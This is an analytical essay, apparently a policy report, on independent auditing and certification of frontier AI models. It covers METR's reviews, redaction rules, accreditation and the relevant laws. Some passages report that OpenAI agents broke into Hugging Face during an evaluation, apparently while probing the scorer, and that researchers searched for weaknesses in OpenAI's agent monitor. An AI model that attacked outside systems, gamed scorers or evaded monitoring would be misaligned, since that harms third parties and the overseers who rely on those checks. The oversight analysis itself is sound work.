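| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Accepted, mainly because of outside evidence such as METR's own tests and months of public use | METR and Anthropic agreed |
| No participant believed the model met the threshold | Disputed, because one of the five never answered the question directly | METR expected Anthropic to correct this |
| The report left out the word "modest" when it described the survey question | Disputed as a slight overstatement | METR expected Anthropic to add the word |
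| The survey is good evidence against the capability | Disputed, because of the small sample, broad answer options and leading wording | Still disputed in the updated review |
| Ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low | Uncertain, because partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically | Still disputed in the updated review |
| The follow-up conversations did not influence the five | Could not fully check, because METR received only summaries | METR saw no sign of strong pressure |
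| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | Thought this likely but did not investigate deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | METR asked for an explicit argument |

Both expected corrections concerned facts that Anthropic could check against its own survey. The disagreements about how much the survey proved remained.

METR's procedure for reviewing Anthropic's report would suit certification. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and finished two versions of the review on 27 April. It assessed the report as Anthropic had written it in the original version, and took the expected changes into account in the updated one. METR published both and promised a further review if the public report changed in a way that affected its opinions. An appendix to the updated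 version describes the issues METR had removed, so readers can still see that Anthropic had miscounted an answer.

METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. For that review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also assessed the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. This is valuable because readers of the public report can't judge whether a company was right to remove passages they haven't seen.

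METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February report. SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August one. According to Reuters, evaluators in SecureBio's tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. If SecureBio disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions on biology, Anthropic could keep the objection from the public. Few other organisations could repeat the review, and if none appeared, readers would not know whether SecureBio had agreed, the review was delayed, or Anthropic had refused to approve it.

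Even when an evaluator can publish, the company doesn't have to answer. In the Belfer Center study by Casper and his colleagues, only 14% of findings of significant risk had a specific and proportionate response on the public record. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Correcting a sentence in a risk report would probably not count, so the study could miss the kind of change METR expected from Anthropic.

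Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal procedures for AI, covering access, company responses, remedies, verification and follow-up. METR has already posted its recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments together with OpenAI's follow-up. For a certification, the contract could set out these steps:

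1. The auditor sends a numbered list of findings that separates facts from judgements.
2. By a fixed date, the developer accepts each finding, corrects it with evidence or disputes it with reasons.
3. The auditor fixes factual errors and keeps the earlier version.
4. Both publish at the same time, with the developer's reply attached to the report.
5. After an agreed period, the auditor checks whether the developer made the changes it promised.

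International rules for air accident investigations work in a similar way. The countries involved normally have 60 days to comment on a draft report. The investigators then either revise the draft or, if the country that commented wishes, attach its comments. This lets readers see the objection while the investigators keep control of their findings.

A developer that rejects the auditor's conclusion can still release the model unless a law or an authority prevents it. The auditor can refuse to sign the certificate, which puts more pressure on the developer if a customer, insurer or regulator requires the certificate than if the developer commissioned it only for publicity.

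### Redactions and employees' statements

Evaluators have gradually gained more control over what they publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and rejects the word "audit" for them. During METR's spring 2026 review, Anthropic could still veto publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the text.

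In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed letting outside evaluators control their own findings. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

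On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. That month it also wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI later acknowledged that its planned alignment assessment with METR would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

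| Evaluator and host | Right to publish | Redactions | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | METR can question a redaction publicly without revealing the content |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Needs approval | Anthropic can object before it gives approval | Anthropic decides |
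| Apollo at OpenAI | Will publish two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce can go to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee |

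The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also contact the committee directly and will give it the complete, unredacted findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see any evidence that OpenAI removes. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce does not say that the committee can order the company to restore a passage.

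The restriction on internal-only models would be a serious problem for certification before release, because an auditor bound by it could not publish a verdict until the developer had released the model and people were already using it. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least see some of the limits.

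Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes, allow it to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a safety monitor was off for two days, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Without the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

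The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes when an auditor is about to repeat a serious claim. It also lets the company decide whether some testimony against it becomes public. If only a few people knew about the fault, the request for attestation may reveal who spoke. An auditor should therefore look for documents before asking the company to confirm an employee's statement.

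Developers sometimes have good reasons to redact an auditor's findings. In autumn 2026, an employee of METR and another of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks looking for ways to evade OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR says they found several new weaknesses. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Publishing full instructions for evading a monitor could be dangerous, but readers still need to know that the weaknesses exist and whether OpenAI has fixed them.

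An auditor can make redactions easier to judge by describing the kind of material removed. Sato, a METR employee, did this for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. He said the redactions covered extra details of the assurances METR had sought, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

A dispute over access or publication could proceed as follows:

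1. The auditor makes a written request and explains which claim it needs the information for.
2. If the developer refuses, it gives a reason from an agreed list, such as security, privacy or trade secrets.
3. Both look for a substitute, such as a summary, a reading on the developer's premises or an attestation.
4. Executives and then a board committee consider the request by fixed dates.
5. If the refusal stands, the auditor publishes a record of it and narrows the certificate or refuses to sign.

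The contract could also appoint an outsider, bound to secrecy, to read disputed passages and make a binding decision. The developer would probably resist this when a passage describes a model's architecture, which is one of the developer's most valuable secrets. Without such an outsider, the developer usually makes the final decision on what readers see, but it can't force the auditor to sign.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

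In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI investigated, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports in August. They agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and that about 700 of some 1,200 took part. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

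The accounts differ more clearly in the work behind them. OpenAI had its own staff and records. Three outside researchers had two days on site at first, according to Mother Jones, and six in total after two more visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

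Agreement between these accounts is useful, but it is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations because the outside team relied on OpenAI's records, and a missing log could have misled everyone. Another team could check the number of agents by recounting them, but it would have to interpret their motive. Hugging Face's server records would provide a separate check on the attack, though not on what the agents wrote to each other inside OpenAI.

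People at OpenAI also disagreed about how much the outside team should see. According to Hindustan Times, the company's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep its intellectual property away from outside groups. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. A certification contract could avoid this argument by specifying which logs an auditor may read after an incident, how soon and for how long.

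Neither side in this inquiry was completely detached. OpenAI was investigating its own systems, and Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation before METR hired him to help. Readers should therefore look closely at judgements they can't trace to a record, although these facts don't show that either account is biased.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

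OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Its security staff were looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models when they found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

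The researchers reject this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. In Hindustan Times, an OpenAI spokeswoman says the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

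Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may dismiss someone for a real breach and have legal reasons not to publish the details. But employees can't judge what is safe to tell an auditor if they don't know what the breach was. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

In a letter to OpenAI, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to set clear rules for contact with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

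An auditor should settle the rules for talking with employees before the first interview. The contract should name the communication channels, state which subjects are off limits and protect employees who follow the rules from retaliation. If the developer dismisses an employee who worked with the auditor, a neutral person should be able to see the reasons. These protections would also help the developer, because it could show when an employee had broken a clear rule.

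### Whether to publish dissents

If auditors still disagree after all these steps, the certificate could include the dissenting opinion or give only the majority's verdict. Publishing the dissent preserves information that may become important later. In the spring, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but warned that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. Someone who read only that METR agreed would have missed this warning. By the autumn, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

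A right to dissent also makes it harder for a developer to pressure one auditor, because that auditor can object without the others' permission. And it may improve the majority's reasoning, since the majority would have to answer the objection in public.

There are good arguments against publication too. A detailed dissent could describe a route to a biological weapon or a weakness in a safeguard. A client that needs a single answer may not know how to act on conflicting ones, and a competitor could quote the dissent out of context. Auditors might also dissent routinely to protect themselves in case something goes wrong.

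Dissents could be common even if every auditor is honest. With the invented error rates used earlier, at least one of three auditors would wrongly raise an alarm for 27% of models below the threshold. If every alarm led directly to a published dissent, readers might learn to ignore dissents. The auditors should therefore check the disputed result first and publish only the objections that remain after that check.

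For most certifications, publishing a dissent seems better than withholding it. The dissent can state which claim the auditor rejects, how strong the contrary evidence is and what would change the auditor's mind, while leaving dangerous technical details to the confidential annex. The majority should reply in the same document, and the certificate should mention the dissent on its first page, because many readers will read only that page.

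## Getting a verdict accepted and keeping it valid

A certificate is useful only if governments, customers or insurers who took no part in the tests are willing to rely on it. In most industries, an accreditation body examines each laboratory so that they don't have to. No accreditation body yet does this for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Several new laws require or encourage audits of AI developers, but these laws mostly concern whether a company followed its procedures and contain little on how to establish what its model can do.

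### How a laboratory's result crosses a border

Suppose a laboratory in Vietnam measures the lead in a toy's paint, and a shop in Germany wants to rely on the result. The shop has never heard of the laboratory, but three international standards make the result easier to trust:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** covers testing laboratories, including their staff, equipment, methods and impartiality.
- **ISO/IEC 17065** covers bodies that certify products, which go beyond a measurement and state that the toy meets a standard.
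- **ISO/IEC 17011** covers the accreditation bodies that check the other two.

Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate each other. Those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, which is called mutual recognition. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up such an arrangement for laboratories in 2000.

An accreditation covers only named kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to measure lead can't use that accreditation to vouch for its fire tests, and an AI auditor accredited for cyber evaluations should not be able to use it for biology evaluations.

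Mutual recognition also covers only the measurement, and each country still applies its own rule. If the laboratory finds 80 milligrams of lead per kilogram, a country with a limit of 90 would accept the toy and a country with a limit of 60 would reject it, even though both trust the number. AI developers set their own thresholds, so a signed score or capability claim could be accepted elsewhere more easily than a signed finding that a model is below a threshold.

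### Which parts exist for frontier AI

| Part of the system | In other industries | For dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Common test standard | Detailed methods, often with a pass mark | Draft and voluntary guidance, with no pass mark |
| Accredited laboratories | Many, each for named tests | None known |
| Proficiency tests | Regular rounds with reference values | Joint exercises between government institutes, without reference values |
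| Oversight of auditors | Accreditation bodies, and regulators in some fields | California has until 2028 to write criteria; a federal licence is only proposed |
| Mutual recognition | International agreements | None known; institutes share methods but don't accept each other's verdicts |

Companies can get accredited certification for how they manage AI. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. To be certified, a company has to show that it has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews risks. The certificate does not show that any model is below a biology or cyber threshold, though a customer could easily assume that it does.

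Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope this arrangement would let the body keep up with the private sector while still having public authority.

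Inspectors of financial audits can reopen the files and check whether the auditor missed a false invoice. An inspector of AI audits could reread transcripts and look for broken tools, but might need to run the model again to learn whether better elicitation would have changed the result. To allow this, the developer would have to keep old checkpoints available, possibly for years.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. This could make certificates matter before any general law requires them, because a ministry could refuse to buy a model without one.

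### What each authority requires or accepts

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring independent audits. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

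California's governor signed two bills about auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed organisation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

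The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law or pledge | Status | Who may audit | What they check | If findings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No outside auditor required; the EU's AI Office may appoint experts | The developer must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and the AI Office may run its own evaluation | No set procedure |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Independent evaluators with suitable expertise, with exceptions | Capability results and other evidence about systemic risks | The AI Office receives available outside reports, but there is no set procedure |
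| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Company procedures | No procedure in the audit rules |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 2028; audits voluntary | Auditors that the state designates | Risks of AI systems, and controls needed to comply with state law | No set procedure |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Auditors on a state registry | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
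| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No independent audit required | No required audit | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge of September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator; qualifications unconfirmed | Internal controls; further details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | A competent third party; for very large developers, also a licensed one | Company procedures; for very large developers, also whether they reduce risk enough | The government could order another assessment |

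The EU's Code comes closest to requiring what a capability certificate needs. Developers that sign it commit to having outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early and could not appoint one. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it means that a shortage of auditors could reduce outside testing of the most advanced models, which may need it most.

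### An audit of procedures can miss a dangerous ability

The auditor in Illinois will report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework. The auditor must also assess internal controls, explain its methods, name the people involved and list their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, so this will be a certification in the ordinary sense.

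Suppose a framework calls for five cyber tests with a limit of one million tokens each. The company runs all five, records the results and follows its rules for release. An auditor might correctly find that the company complied, even if the model could take over a network with ten million tokens. The auditor can recommend better tests, but the company hasn't broken its promise by running the weak ones it agreed to.

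The audit could still support a capability certificate. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company tested the version it released, whether managers saw the worst results and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing a score. Outside testers often can't check these things.

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would also require the licensed assessor to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about this if one expected larger medical benefits. A narrower question about capabilities would be easier for assessors to answer consistently.

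Of the laws and pledges in the table, the bill has the most developed procedures for handling disagreement. The government could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it and could read the unredacted text in private. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict or suspend the model.

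None of these provisions determines which of two conflicting assessments the government should believe. A second assessment might only add another opinion, so the order for it should specify whether the new team must repeat the original method, look for errors in it or use a different method.

### The hope of testing once

In February 2025, a partnership between the American AI Safety Institute and Scale AI seemed to offer a simple way to make one set of test results usable in several countries. The two would develop tests together, and Scale AI said developers could take them once and share the results with a global network of government institutes. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that Scale was the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf.

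The arrangement offered much less than mutual recognition. Developers could choose whether to share the results, and no government undertook to accept them. Scale gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as example subjects, so even a widely accepted score might have been of little use for assessing the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

There appears to be no public record of several governments accepting a model based on one of these tests. The institute became CAISI in June 2025. That month Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta. Scale had been an evaluator independent of the main developers in February, but now one of them owned almost half of it. It is unclear whether this ended the arrangement or the arrangement simply lapsed.

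A recognition agreement would have to deal with such changes. The Illinois rule on financial interests would prevent Meta from hiring Scale as its auditor. But the audit rules don't clearly prevent Scale from auditing one of Meta's rivals, even though Meta could gain from a harsh report or from what Scale learned. Accreditation should therefore require an auditor to report ownership changes immediately, and the accreditation body should decide which clients the auditor may keep.

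American states have taken some smaller steps towards accepting each other's or the federal government's work:

- The Illinois Act tells a state agency to designate federal rules that are equivalent to its own or stricter. They must include independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow those rules counts as compliant in Illinois to the extent that it meets them.
- California's SB 813 tells the state agency to reduce duplication where practicable, including by allowing the reuse of audits prepared for similar requirements.
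- The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. Both refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The similar definitions should make it easier to accept one compliance audit under both systems. They would not make two capability tests equivalent, because neither text specifies the tasks, harness or budget.

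A realistic first agreement would cover only the evidence. Two institutes could agree to accept each other's transcripts and scores for one kind of cyber test, once both had passed the same proficiency test. Each would then apply its own threshold to reach a verdict. They would also need the developers' permission to share the evidence.

### How a developer could choose the most lenient auditor

If every authority accepts any recognised auditor, a developer has more reason to look for a lenient one. It could even benefit from hiring several equally good auditors and publishing only the most favourable result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each auditor raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and that their errors are independent. If the developer hires three auditors, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is about 66% (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), compared with 30% for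 a single auditor.

| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The developer hired one auditor, which cleared the model | 7.7% |
| The developer hired three and would publish any clean report | 14.1% |
| The developer hired three, two raised an alarm and one cleared the model | 80.3% |

The published report could be identical in all three cases. Readers can't interpret it without knowing how many auditors the developer hired and what the others found.

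Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove most of this problem, but it requires enough qualified auditors. Disclosure is easier to introduce. Before work starts, the developer and auditor could list the audit in a public register, with the model, claim, protocol and expected completion date. For an unreleased model, the register could use a code name and add the product name at release. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason, since they could otherwise publish only the successful ones.

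The register should also show audits that ended early. When an American public company changes its financial auditor, it normally has to disclose the change within four business days and report certain recent disagreements with the auditor. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file that letter. An AI auditor could similarly be required to report that an engagement ended and give the reason in general terms, even if a confidentiality agreement covers the findings.

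In Illinois, a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the audit rules require no public notice if the developer dismisses the auditor before the report is finished. The developer would still need another auditor to complete that year's audit, but readers might never learn about the first one. An earlier text of the law, published by the Illinois General Assembly, set a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have the audit done and $3 million for later ones. Dismissing one auditor and hiring another would not clearly count as such a failure.

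The FRONTIER Act would make an assessment harder for a developer to suppress by requiring the licensed assessor to send it to the government and the developer at the same time. Assessors would also have a reason to be strict, because the government would have to revoke their licence if models they had verified failed to meet the required standard, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The developer would still choose which licensed assessor to hire, so the government would need to compare how often different assessors find serious problems. A low rate would be a good reason to repeat some of an assessor's work, although the assessor may simply have safer clients.

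California will have weaker tools. Under SB 813, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor records when it develops its rules for suspending auditors. But developers don't have to use a designated auditor, so one that fears a strict designated auditor can hire someone else or go without an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

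### When a finding should expire

A finding that a model has reached a threshold usually stays valid for that checkpoint, because the auditors have shown that the ability exists. A finding that it has not reached the threshold can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, for example because someone publishes a better harness or computing becomes cheaper.

The one-page protocol for the invented Model X assumed an attacker with $5,000 of computing for each network. At $5 per million tokens, that paid for ten attempts of 100 million tokens. If the price falls to $2.50, the same budget would buy twenty attempts, or ten that are twice as long. The certificate's claim about a $5,000 attacker would then go beyond what the auditors tested.

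These changes should trigger at least a partial re-test:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint or further training | The model may have gained abilities | The common core, and the tasks it came closest to solving |
| Stronger harness | The same model may get further | Failed tasks, with the new harness |
| New tools, such as internet access or helper agents | The model may be able to take steps it could not take before | Tasks on which those tools could help |
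| Larger budget or cheaper computing | An attacker can make longer or more numerous attempts | The longest runs, with a higher limit |
| Changed safeguards | The old result no longer shows how well the protections work | Attacks on the safeguards; a capability test with safeguards off stays valid |
| Release of the model's weights | Anyone can remove safeguards and train the model further | Tests with further training, before the release |
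| Leaked or faulty tasks | The original evidence may be wrong | Replacement tasks |

A partial re-test that runs only the common core would cost each auditor $20,000 under the earlier budget, compared with $120,000 for the full set of tests. If the new checkpoint does noticeably better on the core, the auditors should run the rest. They should decide beforehand how large an improvement requires the full set, because the developer will be under pressure to release the model when the result comes in.

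The developer will know about many of these changes before anyone else, so the contract should require it to tell the auditor before making them. But outsiders may be the first to notice a better harness or a new attack, so the certificate should also expire on a fixed date, even if the developer reports no changes.

Laws define these triggers more loosely. The Illinois Act requires each developer's framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a substantial modification include a new option to train the model further, the release of its weights and an added feature. Annual audits in Illinois and federal assessments every six months would not reliably take place before the next important model change.

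Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. A finding would lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stopped being true. Automated monitoring could detect a changed context length within minutes, but not whether the change gave the model a dangerous new ability.

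### How METR revised its published results

Published results can also change because the evaluator improves its method or finds a mistake. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 137 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it used a larger set of tasks and different testing software, and its estimate for the same model rose 56%, to 214 minutes.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, although neither the model nor its performance on the tasks had changed.

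Suppose a rule had required stronger safeguards above 13 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been above that threshold in February and below it in March. But METR's original 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so the correction was small compared with the uncertainty already reported. The sound verdict would have been "not ruled out" both times. An evaluator that often has to reverse its verdict after small corrections is probably giving too little weight to its margins of error.

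METR's revisions raised some scores and lowered others, and certificates should set a different rule for each case. If a corrected score is higher, the developer should apply stronger safeguards while the auditors check it, because people may already be using the model. If the corrected score is lower, the developer should keep its existing safeguards until the auditors have confirmed the new verdict, because a mistaken correction could lead the developer to remove safeguards that the model still needs.

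Revisions also make certificates harder to compare. GPT-5 has scored both 137 and 214 minutes under different versions of the evaluation, so a client comparing two models' certificates could mistake a revision for a difference in capability. Every certificate should give the versions of the task set, harness and calculation. When one of these changes, the auditor should re-test or recalculate some older models, as METR did.

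### How to revise or withdraw a certificate

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to clearly identify any change to a report and, where appropriate, give the reason. An AI auditor should do the same and keep the old version available. If it replaced a report without notice, a regulator and a developer might argue about a verdict without realising they had read different versions.

A public register could give each certificate one of these labels:

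| Label | When to use it | What people who rely on it should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No known trigger has occurred and the expiry date has not passed | Check that their own use matches the tested conditions |
| **Under review** | A trigger has occurred, or someone has found a possible error | Avoid new uses that depend on the finding |
| **Revised** | The auditors changed a figure or condition but can still support a verdict | Read the new version before relying on it |
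| **Withdrawn** | The evidence no longer supports the verdict | Treat the model as if the threshold were not ruled out |
| **Expired** | The end date passed without a new test | Ask for a new test |

The FRONTIER Act's timetable could be a starting point for reviews. A licensed assessor would have seven days to report that an earlier finding was no longer valid. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response, and the assessor another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The developer would have to send the response and the judgment to the government within 21 days of receiving the report.

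Three weeks is reasonable for agreeing on a repair but too long to leave a misleading certificate in place. The auditor should change the label to "under review" on the day it confirms that a trigger has occurred, then investigate. It should also notify everyone who registered as relying on the certificate, since an insurer or government department may not check the register every day.

The auditor needs to be able to put a certificate under review without the developer's permission. The developer could challenge the decision through the dispute procedure, but the certificate should stay under review in the meantime. If the developer ends the contract, the register should show when the auditor last checked the finding. If the auditor then no longer has enough access to know whether the finding is true, it should withdraw the certificate.

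An auditor may hesitate to withdraw a certificate if doing so would immediately end an insurance policy, since that could leave hospitals or banks without cover. Contracts that rely on a certificate could let cover continue for a short grace period, perhaps 14 days, while the developer adds safeguards or restricts the model. The grace period should not apply when the danger is immediate.

For a model with public weights, even a quick withdrawal has limited effect, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them. Auditors should therefore require a wider margin before they certify such a model, and test it with the further training and better harnesses that users are likely to try later.
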